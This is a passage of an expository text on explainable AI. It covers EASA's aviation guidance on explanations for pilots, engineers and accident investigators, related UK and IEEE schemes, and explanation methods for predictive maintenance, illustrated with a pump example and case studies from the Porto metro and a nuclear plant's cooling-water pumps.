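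People affected by a decision probably need explanations at two points, whatever the law entitles them to. A refused applicant needs the main reasons with the refusal so that she can decide whether to contest it. If she does, her lawyer may want to know whether the model treats a whole group unfairly, which an explanation of her case alone can't establish.

The eight classes leave out developers and maintenance engineers because McDermid and colleagues focus on people outside the development process. Aviation regulators have had to include both groups.

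### End users, engineers and investigators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and writes safety rules for European aviation. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, which describes what companies may have to show to get a system approved. The paper is guidance, not law, but it is unusually specific about explanations.

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It divides the audience in two. Operational explainability is for end users, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. Development and post-operations explainability is for the engineers who build the system, the authorities who certify it and the investigators who examine it after an accident.

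Engineers, certifiers and investigators want a very detailed view of how the system works inside. They need to connect inputs to outputs, find the conditions in which the model performs badly, and detect bias in the model or its data. A pilot wants to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has just done. Details of the model's internal workings could be very useful to a developer but incomprehensible to a pilot.

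Maintenance engineers appear on both sides of EASA's split because they do two different jobs. An engineer who uses software to predict that a bearing will wear out is an end user. If she is trying to find out why an automatic taxiing system turned the wrong way, she is repairing the AI itself and needs something closer to what an investigator needs.

The second audience is everyone other than end users who needs an explanation at any stage of the system's life. The company seeking approval has to list these people with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, describe what each group needs, and choose methods to provide it. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviours. EASA expects global explanations to be mainly for engineers, certifiers and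 investigators, while local ones could be useful to everybody. The company also has to record enough data for investigators to reconstruct events.

EASA expects the needs of engineers and investigators to depend mainly on criticality, meaning how much harm a failure could do, and those of end users to depend heavily on how authority is divided between the person and the system.

Suppose one cockpit tool suggests radio frequencies and another suggests which airport to divert to. The pilot makes the final decision in both cases, so the tools have the same authority. But a bad diversion could leave an aircraft short of fuel, so certifiers would examine the second tool much more closely. The pilot presumably has more need to question it too. EASA allows for this by also asking companies to consider the need for explanation separately for each output that matters to the pilot's task. Authority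 is therefore better seen as a starting point for determining an end user's needs than as the only factor.

In Issue 02, EASA also said that it would initially refuse supervised machine learning in aircraft components at the two highest assurance levels, which demand the most rigorous development. It had too little experience with the technology, and there was no accepted way yet to show compliance with some of its more demanding objectives. For these components, EASA responded to higher stakes by excluding machine learning rather than asking for deeper explanation. EASA also considers explanation impractical unless the company has first shown that the system performs as intended, which partly agrees with the philosophers who put reliability first.

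### Five attributes of an explanation for end users

EASA divides operational explainability into five attributes so that certifiers can assess it. In an invented case that illustrates these attributes, a cockpit assistant recommends that a crew divert from airport A to airport B because the crosswind at A will probably exceed the aircraft's limit by the time they arrive.

**Understandability** means the explanation is clear and unambiguous to someone in the middle of the task. "Crosswind at A above limit from 14:20" would probably qualify, but "Suitability of A: 0.31" would not, because the pilot can't tell what the number measures.

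**Relevance** means that the pilot can use the explanation to assess whether the recommendation is appropriate. EASA suggests six things that it might contain:

- the goal of the recommendation
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training
- its usual way of reasoning, including the steps or the weight of each factor
- the features of the present situation that it took into account
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
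- the sources of its data

The last item matters because two pilots using different weather information, such as the radar and a forecast from the airline, could disagree about the diversion without realising why.

These items cover levels 2, 3 and 5 fairly well, but none is a what-if answer, or counterfactual. A pilot deciding whether to divert would surely like to know how far the wind would have to drop for A to be acceptable again. EASA presents the list only as a first set of criteria, so a company could add counterfactuals. The omission still seems strange, since the crew would learn from a counterfactual what to watch for during the next ten minutes.

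**Level of abstraction** is the amount of detail. The assistant could give the crosswind alone, or add the fuel remaining, the runway length at B and the weight it gave to each.

**Timeliness** covers when explanations arrive and in what order. Some should come before the flight. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what pilots learn about a system in training and can later use to work out for themselves why it did something. During the flight, the system should inform the crew before taking any action that will affect how they fly. For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should inform them first, because the aircraft will handle differently and the change could startle them. Other explanations can wait until afterwards or until somebody asks.

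**Validity** is the attribute closest to fidelity. The company must ensure that each explanation is valid, but EASA doesn't suggest how to demonstrate this, although it does for the other four attributes. This is a serious gap because a pilot in flight cannot check whether the stated reason affected the recommendation. Before approval, a company could use the kind of test that Winikoff and colleagues propose, removing the crosswind at A in a simulator to see whether the assistant still recommends B.

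### Urgency, expertise and trust

Urgency is the simplest of EASA's three main reasons to vary the amount of detail in an explanation. In some emergencies, EASA sees no benefit in giving a pilot any explanation until afterwards, so the detail has to come beforehand, through training and certification.

Expertise has a less predictable effect. EASA reasons that a novice may need detailed information or advice to follow a recommendation, while an experienced user will have different needs. Studies of working professionals suggest that the difference is more complicated than experts needing less explanation.

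In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had air traffic controllers think aloud while watching two AI agents direct simulated aircraft. Hawk follows rules and decides only the next instruction for each aircraft. Falcon calculates the most efficient plans for many aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display highlighted the others that each agent treated as limiting what that aircraft could safely do. Falcon's display also showed its plans.

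The controllers used this information to find fault with the agents. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind it was catching up. The controllers objected that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which was "basically nothing". Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Closing at 12 knots, the faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to gain 5 miles. A layperson shown the same highlighted aircraft would probably have found the warning sensible.

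The controllers needed little explanation of the algorithm but a good deal of information about which aircraft had influenced it. They saw the value of Falcon's complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret", and Hawk's behaviour was generally easier to follow. This may be because Falcon displays more information, but Falcon is also a more complicated agent. The findings are preliminary, the paper doesn't give the number of controllers, and they were watching a simulation rather than taking responsibility for real aircraft.

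Hoffman and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals and found that needs vary greatly with a person's role. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Some had to understand a system well enough to explain it to someone else, which is a harder test than being satisfied with an explanation themselves. Interviewees also wanted access to engineers or suppliers they trusted, a need that is easy to overlook when people think of explanation as something on a screen. The supervisor at the plant may learn more from a ten-minute call to the model's developer than from any display.

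EASA's treatment of trust is the least convincing of the three. EASA says that people who trust a system may accept a less detailed explanation, while people with little trust may ask for more detail before accepting a decision. This is a plausible prediction of what people will ask for, but using it to decide what to show them could do harm, because people who trust a system may stop checking it, as the recruiters with the more accurate AI seem to have done.

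EASA recognises that an explanation should sometimes lower trust, as when it warns that the system is malfunctioning. The controllers' trust fell when they saw an agent repeatedly fail to plan early for a pair of aircraft. They could also distrust an agent that behaved transparently and safely if it didn't control traffic as a competent professional would.

It might be better to set the amount of detail by how reliable the system has proved in similar conditions, regardless of how the user feels about it. Issue 02 allows this, since the designer can set a default amount of detail, the user can adjust it, or the system can adapt it to the situation within fixed limits. A sensible designer would let pilots shorten the reasons for a routine recommendation but not switch off the warnings.

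### Whether needs rise with autonomy

EASA's levels of autonomy can be used to test whether people need more explanation when a system does more by itself. The table applies the levels to a flight diversion. The levels and the division of authority come from Issue 02, but most details of the diversion are invented.

| EASA level | Who decides and acts | What the end user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
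| 1A: augmentation | The pilot decides and acts, with a clearer display of the weather | Nothing more than existing displays provide |
| 1B: assistance | The system recommends an airport, and the pilot decides and acts | Why it chose this airport, and how close the alternatives are |
| 2A: cooperation | The pilot chooses the airport, and the system sets up the approach while she oversees it | What it has done and what it will do next |
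| 2B: collaboration | The pilot and a virtual co-pilot work out the choice together | Its reasons, and its answers to her what-if questions |
| 3A: supervised automation | The system diverts the aircraft, and a remote supervisor can override it | What it decided, why it needs her attention and what she can still change |
| 3B: full automation | The system decides and acts alone | There is no end user |

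The idea holds up reasonably well at the lower levels. EASA sees no need for any special explanation at 1A but does from 1B upwards, and at 2B the pilot needs enough depth to argue with the system. But the need doesn't obviously rise from 1B to 2A. At 1B the pilot needs reasons because she has to choose the airport herself with the system's advice, whereas at 2A the system carries out a choice she has already made, so she may need only a running account of its actions.

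At 3A, EASA asks only for a vague "appropriate level of explanation or information", perhaps because Issue 02 wasn't written to cover this level in detail. A remote supervisor needs more background than a pilot on board would, and may have less time to take it in. If she looks after ten aircraft and each needs her attention once in 50 hours of flight, she'll receive an alert about every five hours, concerning a flight she hasn't been following.

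At 3B there is no end user who needs an explanation, but EASA expects the other kind of explainability to remain necessary at every level. If only operators' needs counted, the most autonomous aircraft would need the least explaining, which would be absurd. If a fully autonomous aircraft diverts to an airport with a runway too short for it, investigators will need to know as much as they would have with a crew on board. They may need to learn more from the system's records, since no pilot can tell them what happened.

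Engineers and certifiers probably need more explanation at 3B. A pilot can sometimes catch a mistake that they missed, but without a pilot, they have to find it before the aircraft flies. EASA doesn't state this, but it can be inferred from the scheme. Neither of EASA's two kinds of explainability is designed for passengers or people on the ground, so a family who wanted to know why an autonomous aircraft had crashed would depend on what the investigators published.

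Greater autonomy changes both who needs an explanation and how much they need. As autonomy increases, end users need more explanation, though not at a steady rate, until they eventually need none. The people who build, approve and investigate the system have to understand more of what an operator would once have handled.

### EASA's proposals since 2024

EASA began to turn its guidance into regulation in November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as a response to the EU's AI Act and a possible basis for the use of AI across aviation. It sets general standards for AI systems that assist or cooperate with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the standards to each area of aviation.

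The proposal keeps authority as the main way of classifying systems. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade magazine article, that safety impact is an additional criterion for adjusting how much assurance a system needs. The proposal would also forbid safety-related systems from learning in service. This makes explanation easier for everyone, since a certifier's account of a model would soon be out of date if the model kept changing.

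In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track how they work. EASA was more permissive in Issue 02, accepting that a company might not always be able to open the black box fully and would then have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. The association is right that calling a system "AI" shouldn't excuse a lower standard of understanding. But its demand would be hard to apply unless it specifies who must understand the system and how deeply, since almost no pilot could explain the code in a conventional autopilot either.

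EASA (2026) extended its guidance to advanced automation in June with Proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper*, which was open for comment until August 12. It covers Level 3 systems, where the end user may be present only remotely or not at all. A blog essay on its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that EASA has kept the split between operational and development explainability. It also describes two new forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system alerts her. In delegated oversight, a separate system replaces the human monitor. Engineers and certifiers would then need explanations of why the monitoring system allowed an action, as well as why the aircraft took it.

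By September 2026 EASA had also added a Level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information in the background with no direct user and no link to a decision. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation should suit "the safety and operational context". This wording applies to users, organisations and authorities, so it separates criticality from authority less sharply than Issue 02 did. The same paper makes the amount of assurance work depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. A tool may not need formal approval if somebody fully and independently checks its output.

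Full automation is still distant in this field. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or 3B systems until 2050. Developers are now demonstrating more modest cockpit systems. Ryan describes one, FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says that the pilot remains the decision-maker and can trace the software's reasoning. A pilot's need for reasons is already close to its highest with a tool like this, because she has to judge the advice and then act on it herself.

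### Two other ways to grade explanations

EASA's scheme is mainly for people who operate, build or examine a system. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, focused first on the people affected by decisions. Its 2020 guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, written with the Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes six types of explanation: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data it used, how fair it is, how safe and accurate the system is, and what impact the decision will have.

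An organisation chooses which types of explanation to put first by considering the setting, the impact on the person, the kind of data, the urgency and the audience. In most cases the rationale and the people responsible come first. When the impact is high, explanations of fairness, safety and consequences often matter too. Under this guidance, higher stakes therefore change which subjects an explanation should cover. Someone refused a kidney transplant may want to know whether the system treats patients like her fairly and what happens to her next, and a more detailed account of the model's arithmetic would answer neither question.

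Urgency has a similar effect in both schemes. When time is short, the British guidance favours explaining the consequences of the decision and the safety of the system over the detailed reasoning behind the decision.

IEEE 7001, the engineering standard whose scale for end users runs from 0 to 5, has separate scales for five groups: users, the public and bystanders, certification agencies, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal disputes. Bystanders are a useful addition to McDermid and colleagues' scheme. A technician working beside the pump may not operate the model or be the subject of its predictions, but she needs to know that the pump could start or stop by itself.

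The standard leaves developers, buyers or regulators to decide what score a particular system must reach for each group. It helps them write a requirement that someone can test, but is little help in deciding what the requirement should be. A higher score isn't always better for the user. The top score for users requires a continuous explanation that adapts to each user's needs, and the air traffic controllers' experience with Falcon suggests that this could become tiring. The plant's supervisor might do best with a system that answers "why?" when the alarm sounds, and a training-room simulator where she can ask "what if?" for as long as she likes.

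## Explanations for maintenance

Once the supervisor has stopped the pump, a technician has to decide what to open, which parts to bring and whether the pump can run until the weekend. The technician can't decide any of this just from knowing that the pump has a 55% chance of failing within a week. Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues argue in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) that a predictive maintenance system's usefulness depends much less on the accuracy of its alerts than on whether people respond with the right action.

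### What a maintainer has to find out

Pashami and colleagues distinguish an anomaly, which is any significant departure from normal behaviour, from a fault, which is a departure beyond what the equipment's specification permits. A fault becomes a failure when it permanently stops the equipment from working. After an alarm, a maintainer has four questions, and each answer depends on the one before:

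1. Is it a fault? The pump may be vibrating because a bearing is worn, or because the plant is pumping a thicker liquid today, which is unusual but allowed.
2. Which component has the fault? A worn bearing, a bent shaft and a loose mounting bolt can all cause vibration.
3. How severe is it, and is it getting worse?
4. What will it lead to? The technician needs to know how long the pump will last and whether the fault will damage other parts.

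The pump's model provides a rough answer to the fourth question and none to the second or third. That can be expensive, because technicians who pick the wrong component replace a healthy part and don't prevent the failure. *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events* (Gama, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) recounts a well-known story in the field about a train that came in with an alarm in its compressed-air unit. The workshop replaced the wrong part, and the train was back a few hours later with the same problem.

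Feature attribution is by far the most popular kind of explanation in this field, but Pashami and colleagues say it meets none of the needs they list for supporting maintenance decisions. The pump example shows to what extent they are right.

### Shapley attribution on the pump

The best-known attribution method, SHAP, uses an idea from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley about how to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the model's inputs. The share of input i is:

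φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are n inputs, and S is any group of them that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's estimate when it uses only those inputs. The second bracket is what input i adds to the estimate when it joins S. The first bracket weights that amount by the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one.

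In this example, each sensor's whole day of readings counts as one input. The model's estimate is 5% with neither input, 25% with vibration alone, 15% with temperature alone and 55% with both. The two inputs can be added in only two orders, so each order has a weight of one half.

| Order | Vibration adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration first | 25 − 5 = 20 | 55 − 25 = 30 |
| Temperature first | 55 − 15 = 40 | 15 − 5 = 10 |
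| Average | 30 | 20 |

Vibration therefore adds 30 points and temperature 20, and together they account for the whole rise from 5% to 55%.

The two averages don't show a technician the effect of vibration and heat occurring together. Alone, vibration adds 20 points and temperature adds 10. The other 20 points appear only when the two occur together, and the formula splits them equally. The combination may be a better clue than either share, because heat with vibration suggests friction in the bearing, while vibration without heat might suggest a loose bolt.

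The shares also depend on what "not taken into account" means. The table of five levels gave vibration 35 points and temperature 15 for the same alarm because it compared today with a single ordinary day when the bearing was at 60°C. The figures here could come from averaging over many past days, including cold days when the bearing was cooler. Neither attribution is wrong, but a technician who sees both without their baselines would reasonably think one of them is wrong.

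Two inputs give four groups to try, but 2,880 separate readings would give 2²⁸⁸⁰. Software therefore has to sample the groups or combine readings, as in this example.

An attribution doesn't identify the faulty component, but it can narrow the search when each sensor belongs to a particular part of the machine. In work by Pashami and colleagues at a steel plant in Poland, SHAP and counterfactual explanations indicated which measurements had made a rolling mill or its rolls look abnormal, which helped to find the root cause. Pashami and colleagues are right that an attribution leaves the main maintenance questions open, but their "none" seems too strong.

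### Surrogates, rules and past cases

Other methods help with different questions. The answers in this table are invented.

| Method | Question it helps with | Answer for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley attribution | Which sensor should I look at first? | Vibration added 30 points and temperature 20. |
| Local surrogate | How would the estimate move if a reading changed slightly? | Close to today's readings, each extra millimetre per second adds about 10 points. |
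| Rule | What pattern set off the alarm, and does it fit a known fault? | Vibration averaged above 3.5 mm/s and the bearing above 70°C. |
| Similar past cases | What did we find last time, and what happened next? | On the three most similar days, the pump had a worn bearing and failed within nine days. |

A local surrogate approximates the opaque model only near one case. The usual method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of today's readings, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results. Pashami and colleagues warn that a small change in the data can produce very different scores. LIME also handles sequences of sensor readings poorly if it alters each minute separately, because the altered vibration readings jump about in ways a real pump's would not. The formula then describes how the model treats unrealistic data. Shapley calculations that mix readings from different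 days can have the same problem. Altering an hour at a time is more realistic, but someone has to choose the length of the interval.

A rule is easy to read only if its terms are easy to understand. Pashami and colleagues give a rule for wind turbines that detects an overheating generator bearing when the kurtosis of three measurements exceeds 40. Kurtosis is a statistic that rises when a signal has more extreme values. An analyst may find the rule clear, but a technician can't check it by reading a gauge.

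Past cases are the most promising of the four for severity and consequences, because each can come with a repair record. They fail when nothing similar has happened before, which is common because faults are rare. They can also mislead when operating conditions differ. When Pashami and colleagues compared engine temperatures in heavy vehicles, a vehicle with a misaligned cylinder looked clearly different from a healthy fleet in one set of conditions (a statistical distance of 0.058), but its distance from a healthy fleet in other conditions was only 0.002. A search for similar cases could therefore match a faulty engine with healthy ones.

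### Metro trains in Porto

Each train of the Metro do Porto in Portugal has an air production unit, which compresses air for the suspension and other systems. The unit has no backup, so the operator has to withdraw the train as soon as the unit fails. *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance* (Ribeiro, 2022) describes a public set of recordings from these units and notes that the fixed thresholds used in traditional maintenance typically miss their failures.

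Gama and colleagues used six months of data from one unit, with sixteen signals recorded every second. Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal readings. It reconstructs abnormal readings badly, so a large difference between a reading and its reconstruction suggests a problem. The system raises an alarm only when large differences persist.

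A second program runs alongside the network and learns rules that predict the size of the error from the readings. At first it learned four rules, none of which predicted an error large enough to trigger an alarm, because nearly all the data came from normal operation. After the researchers repeated the rare, high-error cases during training, it learned six rules, two of which predicted errors large enough to trigger one.

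The explanation for an alarm on 22 March 2022 was a rule with a single condition on a pressure signal called H1. Gama and colleagues took it to mean that a faulty control valve was letting air escape while the compressor was running to fill the tanks. A Shapley diagram of the same alarm attributed it to several signals. The researchers prefer the rule because it points to one place, and they report that the rules correctly identified the cause in all three failures they studied.

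The published figures are a reason for some caution, because in all three examples the rules predicted errors too low to set off the alarm they were supposed to explain. The alarm threshold was an error of 2.57. The network's errors were 3.83, 2.82 and 2.74, but the rules predicted only 1.63, 1.52 and 1.61. The rules may still have pointed to the right sensors.

It is also unclear which components failed. Gama and colleagues trace a leak on 28 February to the systems that use the compressed air. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) lists that day's failure as a leak in the air dryer. It also lists a leak on 23 March in the systems that use the air, the day after the alarm that Gama and colleagues attribute to a valve. If the two accounts describe the same failures, as the dates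 suggest, at least one of them names the wrong component. Researchers can't score an explanation on whether it identifies the faulty component until someone has established which component failed.

The metro's engineers and maintenance staff compared the alarms with their repair reports. The system had detected every failure that took the train out of service. It had also flagged many abnormal episodes that did not. The staff said these episodes helped them learn things about the unit that its manufacturer had not described. This is useful to an engineer studying the equipment, but a technician would still have to work out which episodes were faults.

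Later work produced much simpler rules. Jakobs, Veloso and Gama (2025), in *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction*, studied another three months of recordings, which contained one air leak and one oil leak. They summarised each half-hour by figures such as its highest and lowest readings before learning the rules. Their system detected the air leak more than two and a half hours before the train's own low-pressure warning, and the oil leak more than two days before it, with no false alarms. The rules were:

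- air leak: the flow meter exceeds 16.05 cubic metres per hour
- oil leak: the flow meter exceeds 16.18 cubic metres per hour

A fixed threshold was enough, at least for these two failures. But the rules are almost identical, so they show that there is a fault without showing what the fault is.

The flow meter is expensive, and the operator can't fit one to every train, so Jakobs and colleagues also learned rules without it. The air leak then corresponded to oil above 72.16°C, and the oil leak mainly to compressor pressure above 10.61 bar. These rules do distinguish the two failures, so leaving out the best detector made the explanation more useful for a repair. But with only one failure of each kind, nobody can know whether the difference would recur. The researchers also note that many other thresholds would fit equally well, so technicians shouldn't treat these as the points where parts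 break.

García-Méndez and colleagues went further by training a model to name the type of failure and explain it in ordinary language. One explanation lists the evidence for an air leak in the dryer: a pressure signal that had changed significantly for more than 30 minutes, two others that had changed significantly for shorter periods, and an abnormal flow reading. This is close to what a technician needs, and the reported accuracy is 99.62%.

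That figure doesn't show that the model would recognise a new failure. The data contain only one failure of each of three types, and the model learns from each reading immediately after classifying it. Once a leak has begun, the model can recognise later readings because they resemble earlier ones from the same leak. The explanations are also incomplete. They come from the yes-or-no tests in the model's decision trees, but the program counts a test only when the reading was above the threshold, so an explanation would omit unusually low pressure even if that led to the diagnosis. The researchers plan to collect data from the operator on whether the system improves productivity.

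### Cooling-water pumps at a nuclear plant

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, worked with the owner of the Salem nuclear plant on pumps that draw cooling water from the Delaware River. The plant generates less electricity when some of these pumps stop, and has to shut down when more than half are unavailable, though they aren't part of its safety systems. The most common problem is fouling, in which grass and debris from the river block the flow.

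*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) used about 220,000 hourly records from 2009 to 2020, about 46,000 of them from periods of fouling. The researchers trained six kinds of model to recognise fouling and tested them on pumps left out of the training data. The table shows median recall, the share of real fouling records that a model identified.

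| Model | Trained on equal numbers of healthy and fouled records | Trained on five healthy records for each fouled one |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 98% | 0% |
| Neural network | 97% | 82% |
| XGBoost (many trees combined) | 97% | 80% |
| Bayesian classifier | 94% | 63% |
| Linear classifier | 88% | 37% |
| Nearest neighbours | 81% | 48% |

A decision tree that people can read did as well as a neural network when the data was balanced, as Rudin would expect, but the typical tree labelled everything healthy when the data was unbalanced. The choice between an interpretable model and an opaque one may depend on how carefully engineers prepare the data. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so the table can't show which model would waste the least of the technicians' time.

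The laboratory built a display for the staff who monitor the equipment. It shows the diagnosis, the model's confidence and a warning if the readings are unlike the training data. Users can ask for an attribution from LIME or SHAP. In one example of fouling, the most important input was the rise in water temperature across the condenser, which was above 14.59 degrees. The motor current was within its acceptable range. Users can also see a 24-hour forecast and how unusual a reading is compared with past data.

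This answers the maintainer's questions better than an attribution alone. A larger temperature rise is a known symptom of fouling, so the operator can judge whether the diagnosis makes physical sense. Failure thresholds on the charts give some idea of severity. The display had room for an estimated time to failure but didn't yet include one.

The display plots the measurements together by default, because an operator asked for this, and shows the attribution only on request. In an earlier evaluation, people had treated the model as one more source of evidence to check against the others, which is how nuclear staff normally work. Walker and colleagues also surveyed 32 people at a conference. Twenty-eight agreed that the attribution chart made them more comfortable with the recommendation, but only 11 were comfortable making decisions without fully understanding the algorithm. Few, if any,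 of the respondents were the operators the laboratory had designed the display for, and none were deciding whether to repair an actual pump.

### When the machine may not be at fault

An alarm can be wrong because of the sensor, the data or the model, so engineers have to maintain the monitoring system as well as the pump. Attributions can suggest where to look for the fault. The table applies this to the plant, assuming a newer version of the pump model also uses the outdoor temperature.

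| Cause of the alarm | What the attributions might show | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing machine: a worn bearing | Vibration and bearing temperature both contribute, on this pump only | A hand-held meter also shows strong vibration, and the technician finds wear |
| Failing sensor: a loose connection | One sensor contributes nearly everything, while related readings stay normal | A hand-held meter shows normal vibration |
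| Changed inputs: the plant starts pumping a hotter liquid | Bearing temperature contributes more on every pump from about the same date | The readings are correct but outside the range of the training data, and the pumps are healthy |
| Fault in the model: it has learned that pumps fail in winter | Outdoor temperature contributes a lot on cold days | The readings are correct and within range, the pump is healthy, and changing only the outdoor temperature removes the alarm |

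These patterns are starting points for an investigation. An attribution would not have exposed the sensor that was wired backwards, because the model received the same inputs that a pump really shaking hard would have produced.

Tests designed to identify the cause can do better. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, studied simulated readings from a tank and a heated vessel. Each incident was caused by a real change in the process, a faulty instrument or data corrupted after it left the instrument, for example by software converting a number wrongly. A set of statistical detectors identified the cause in 234 of 260 incidents (90%). They identified all 100 cases of corruption and 54 of 60 process changes, but only 80 of 100 instrument faults.

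Four language models that received the same evidence without the detectors' verdict identified the cause in only 47% to 59% of incidents. Klymenko therefore left the diagnosis to the detectors and used the language models only to put it into words. Automatic checks kept the explanations consistent with the diagnosis by rejecting any text that named a different cause or contained a number missing from the evidence. In the 26 incidents where the detectors were wrong, every explanation that passed the checks repeated the wrong cause, so a technician reading it would have had no hint of the mistake.

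Changed inputs are dangerous because a model may still report high confidence in its predictions for conditions absent from its training data. Walker and colleagues trained models to predict a motor's temperature using records in which the cooling water warmed by no more than 15°F, then tested them on 972 records in which it warmed by more. One model's ranges should have contained the true temperature 95% of the time, but they contained it for 43% of the records closest to the training data and 4% of those furthest from it. Another model's ranges did not contain the true temperature for any of the furthest records.

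They suggest showing how far a new record is from the training data. The program finds the most similar training record and reports the largest difference in any one measurement. For the pump, it might report that the bearing is 12°C hotter than in that record. The engineer can then see which reading has moved outside what the model was trained on, which a confidence score doesn't show.

Faults inside the model are harder to find, and attributions help more directly with these. Pashami and colleagues describe a model whose training data included a fault only in winter, so it associates the fault with cold weather and misses it in summer. They also show a measurement that keeps rising as a part wears out. In three of four models, its contribution to the prediction stopped rising at a certain point, which makes no physical sense. An engineer could notice either problem in the attributions before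 the model misses a failure. But the attribution method may be wrong, so she should confirm the problem by changing the input and running the model again.

Walker and colleagues propose a way to calculate whether more monitoring is worth paying for. In their invented example, planned maintenance after a warning costs 100 and recovering from unexpected fouling costs 1,000. They calculate that better information reduces the expected cost from 824 to 697, a saving of 127. However, each total adds the cost of maintaining the pump to the cost of leaving it running, and the plant would do only one of these. If the plant always takes the cheaper option, the same figures give an expected cost of 143 without the better information and 107 with it, so the information is worth 36. The method is sensible, but a plant that relied on the published saving could pay more than three times what the monitoring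 was worth.

### Evidence needed before retraining

Retraining can help when the inputs have changed or the model has learned something false. It is the wrong response to a failing machine or sensor. If engineers retrained the pump's model on readings from the backwards sensor, the model would learn that a reading of 6 millimetres per second is harmless and might then fail to flag a pump that was really shaking.

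This can happen without anyone deciding to do it. The Porto detector retrains itself on readings that it classes as normal and adjusts its alarm line to match. That helps it follow gradual changes in ordinary operation, but if a part wore out slowly enough, the detector might come to class the worn part's readings as normal too.

Before retraining the pump's model, an engineer should have at least:

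- independent measurements showing that the sensors are accurate
- inspection results for pumps with and without alarms, so that the new training examples have the right labels
- examples of failures in the new conditions, since a month without any shows only what a healthy pump looks like
- test results for the old and new models on the same failures, from pumps that neither model saw in training.

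The last two matter because recent records from a well-run plant are nearly all healthy. In the Salem results, the typical decision tree caught no fouling when there were five healthy records for each fouled one. A model that never raised an alarm would be right 83% of the time on such data, so an engineer who checked only its overall accuracy might put it into service.

She should also compare the old model's attributions with the new one's. If the old model relied on outdoor temperature because every recorded failure happened in winter, another winter's data will probably strengthen that reliance. To correct this, she would need records of summer failures, or she could remove outdoor temperature from the inputs and test whether the model still catches winter failures.

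## Explanations for preventive action

After the pump's alarm, the supervisor may want to know whether she can change something instead of stopping production. A feature attribution shows that vibration and bearing temperature raised the model's estimate, and temperature is easier to change. A technician points a powerful fan at the bearing housing and lowers the reading from 75°C to 50°C, which is normal on a cold day. The estimate falls from 55% to 25% and the alarm stops. But the bearing keeps wearing, now without a warning, because the heat was a sign of the wear and not its cause.

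The attribution was accurate about the model, but a preventive action has to change the pump.

### The smallest change that stops the alarm

A counterfactual explanation seems closer to what the supervisor wants, since it describes a change. Software usually finds one by solving an optimisation problem that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. In the form given by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, and adapted to the pump, it is:

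minimise d(x′, x), subject to f(x′) < 30% and x′ ∈ P

Here x is today's readings, x′ is an altered set of readings, and f(x′) is the model's estimate for the altered set. The function d measures how far apart the two sets are. P contains only plausible readings, so it excludes a negative vibration or a bearing colder than the air around it. The program searches for the plausible readings closest to today's that bring the estimate below the alarm line.

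Which change is closest depends on how the engineer defines distance. If only one reading may change, either vibration has to fall from 6 millimetres per second to just under 3.5, or temperature has to fall from 75°C to just under 55°C. To compare millimetres per second with degrees, the engineer might divide each change by the amount that reading usually varies from day to day. If those amounts are 0.5 millimetres per second and 5°C, the vibration change counts as five units and the temperature change as four, so the program chooses the temperature change. If temperature usually varied by only 2.5°C, the same temperature change would count as eight units and the program would choose the vibration change, even though the bearing would be just as worn.

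### When a counterfactual is also advice

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera observe that a counterfactual tells people where they need to get to but not how to get there. Before the supervisor can treat one as advice about the pump, several things have to be true:

- She can make the change, and its real cost roughly matches its distance in the formula.
- She knows what else the change will alter.
- The thing she changes is a cause of failure.
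- The model's estimates stay accurate after the change.
- The pump and the model don't change in other ways before she acts.

The second condition fails whenever one input affects another. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a team wants a better rice harvest and can choose only where to put the paddy. The counterfactual might have the paddy on higher ground. But moving it 100 metres uphill could make it 1°C colder, so the predicted harvest might not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that making the listed changes is guaranteed to produce the counterfactual readings only if the altered inputs do not affect other inputs.

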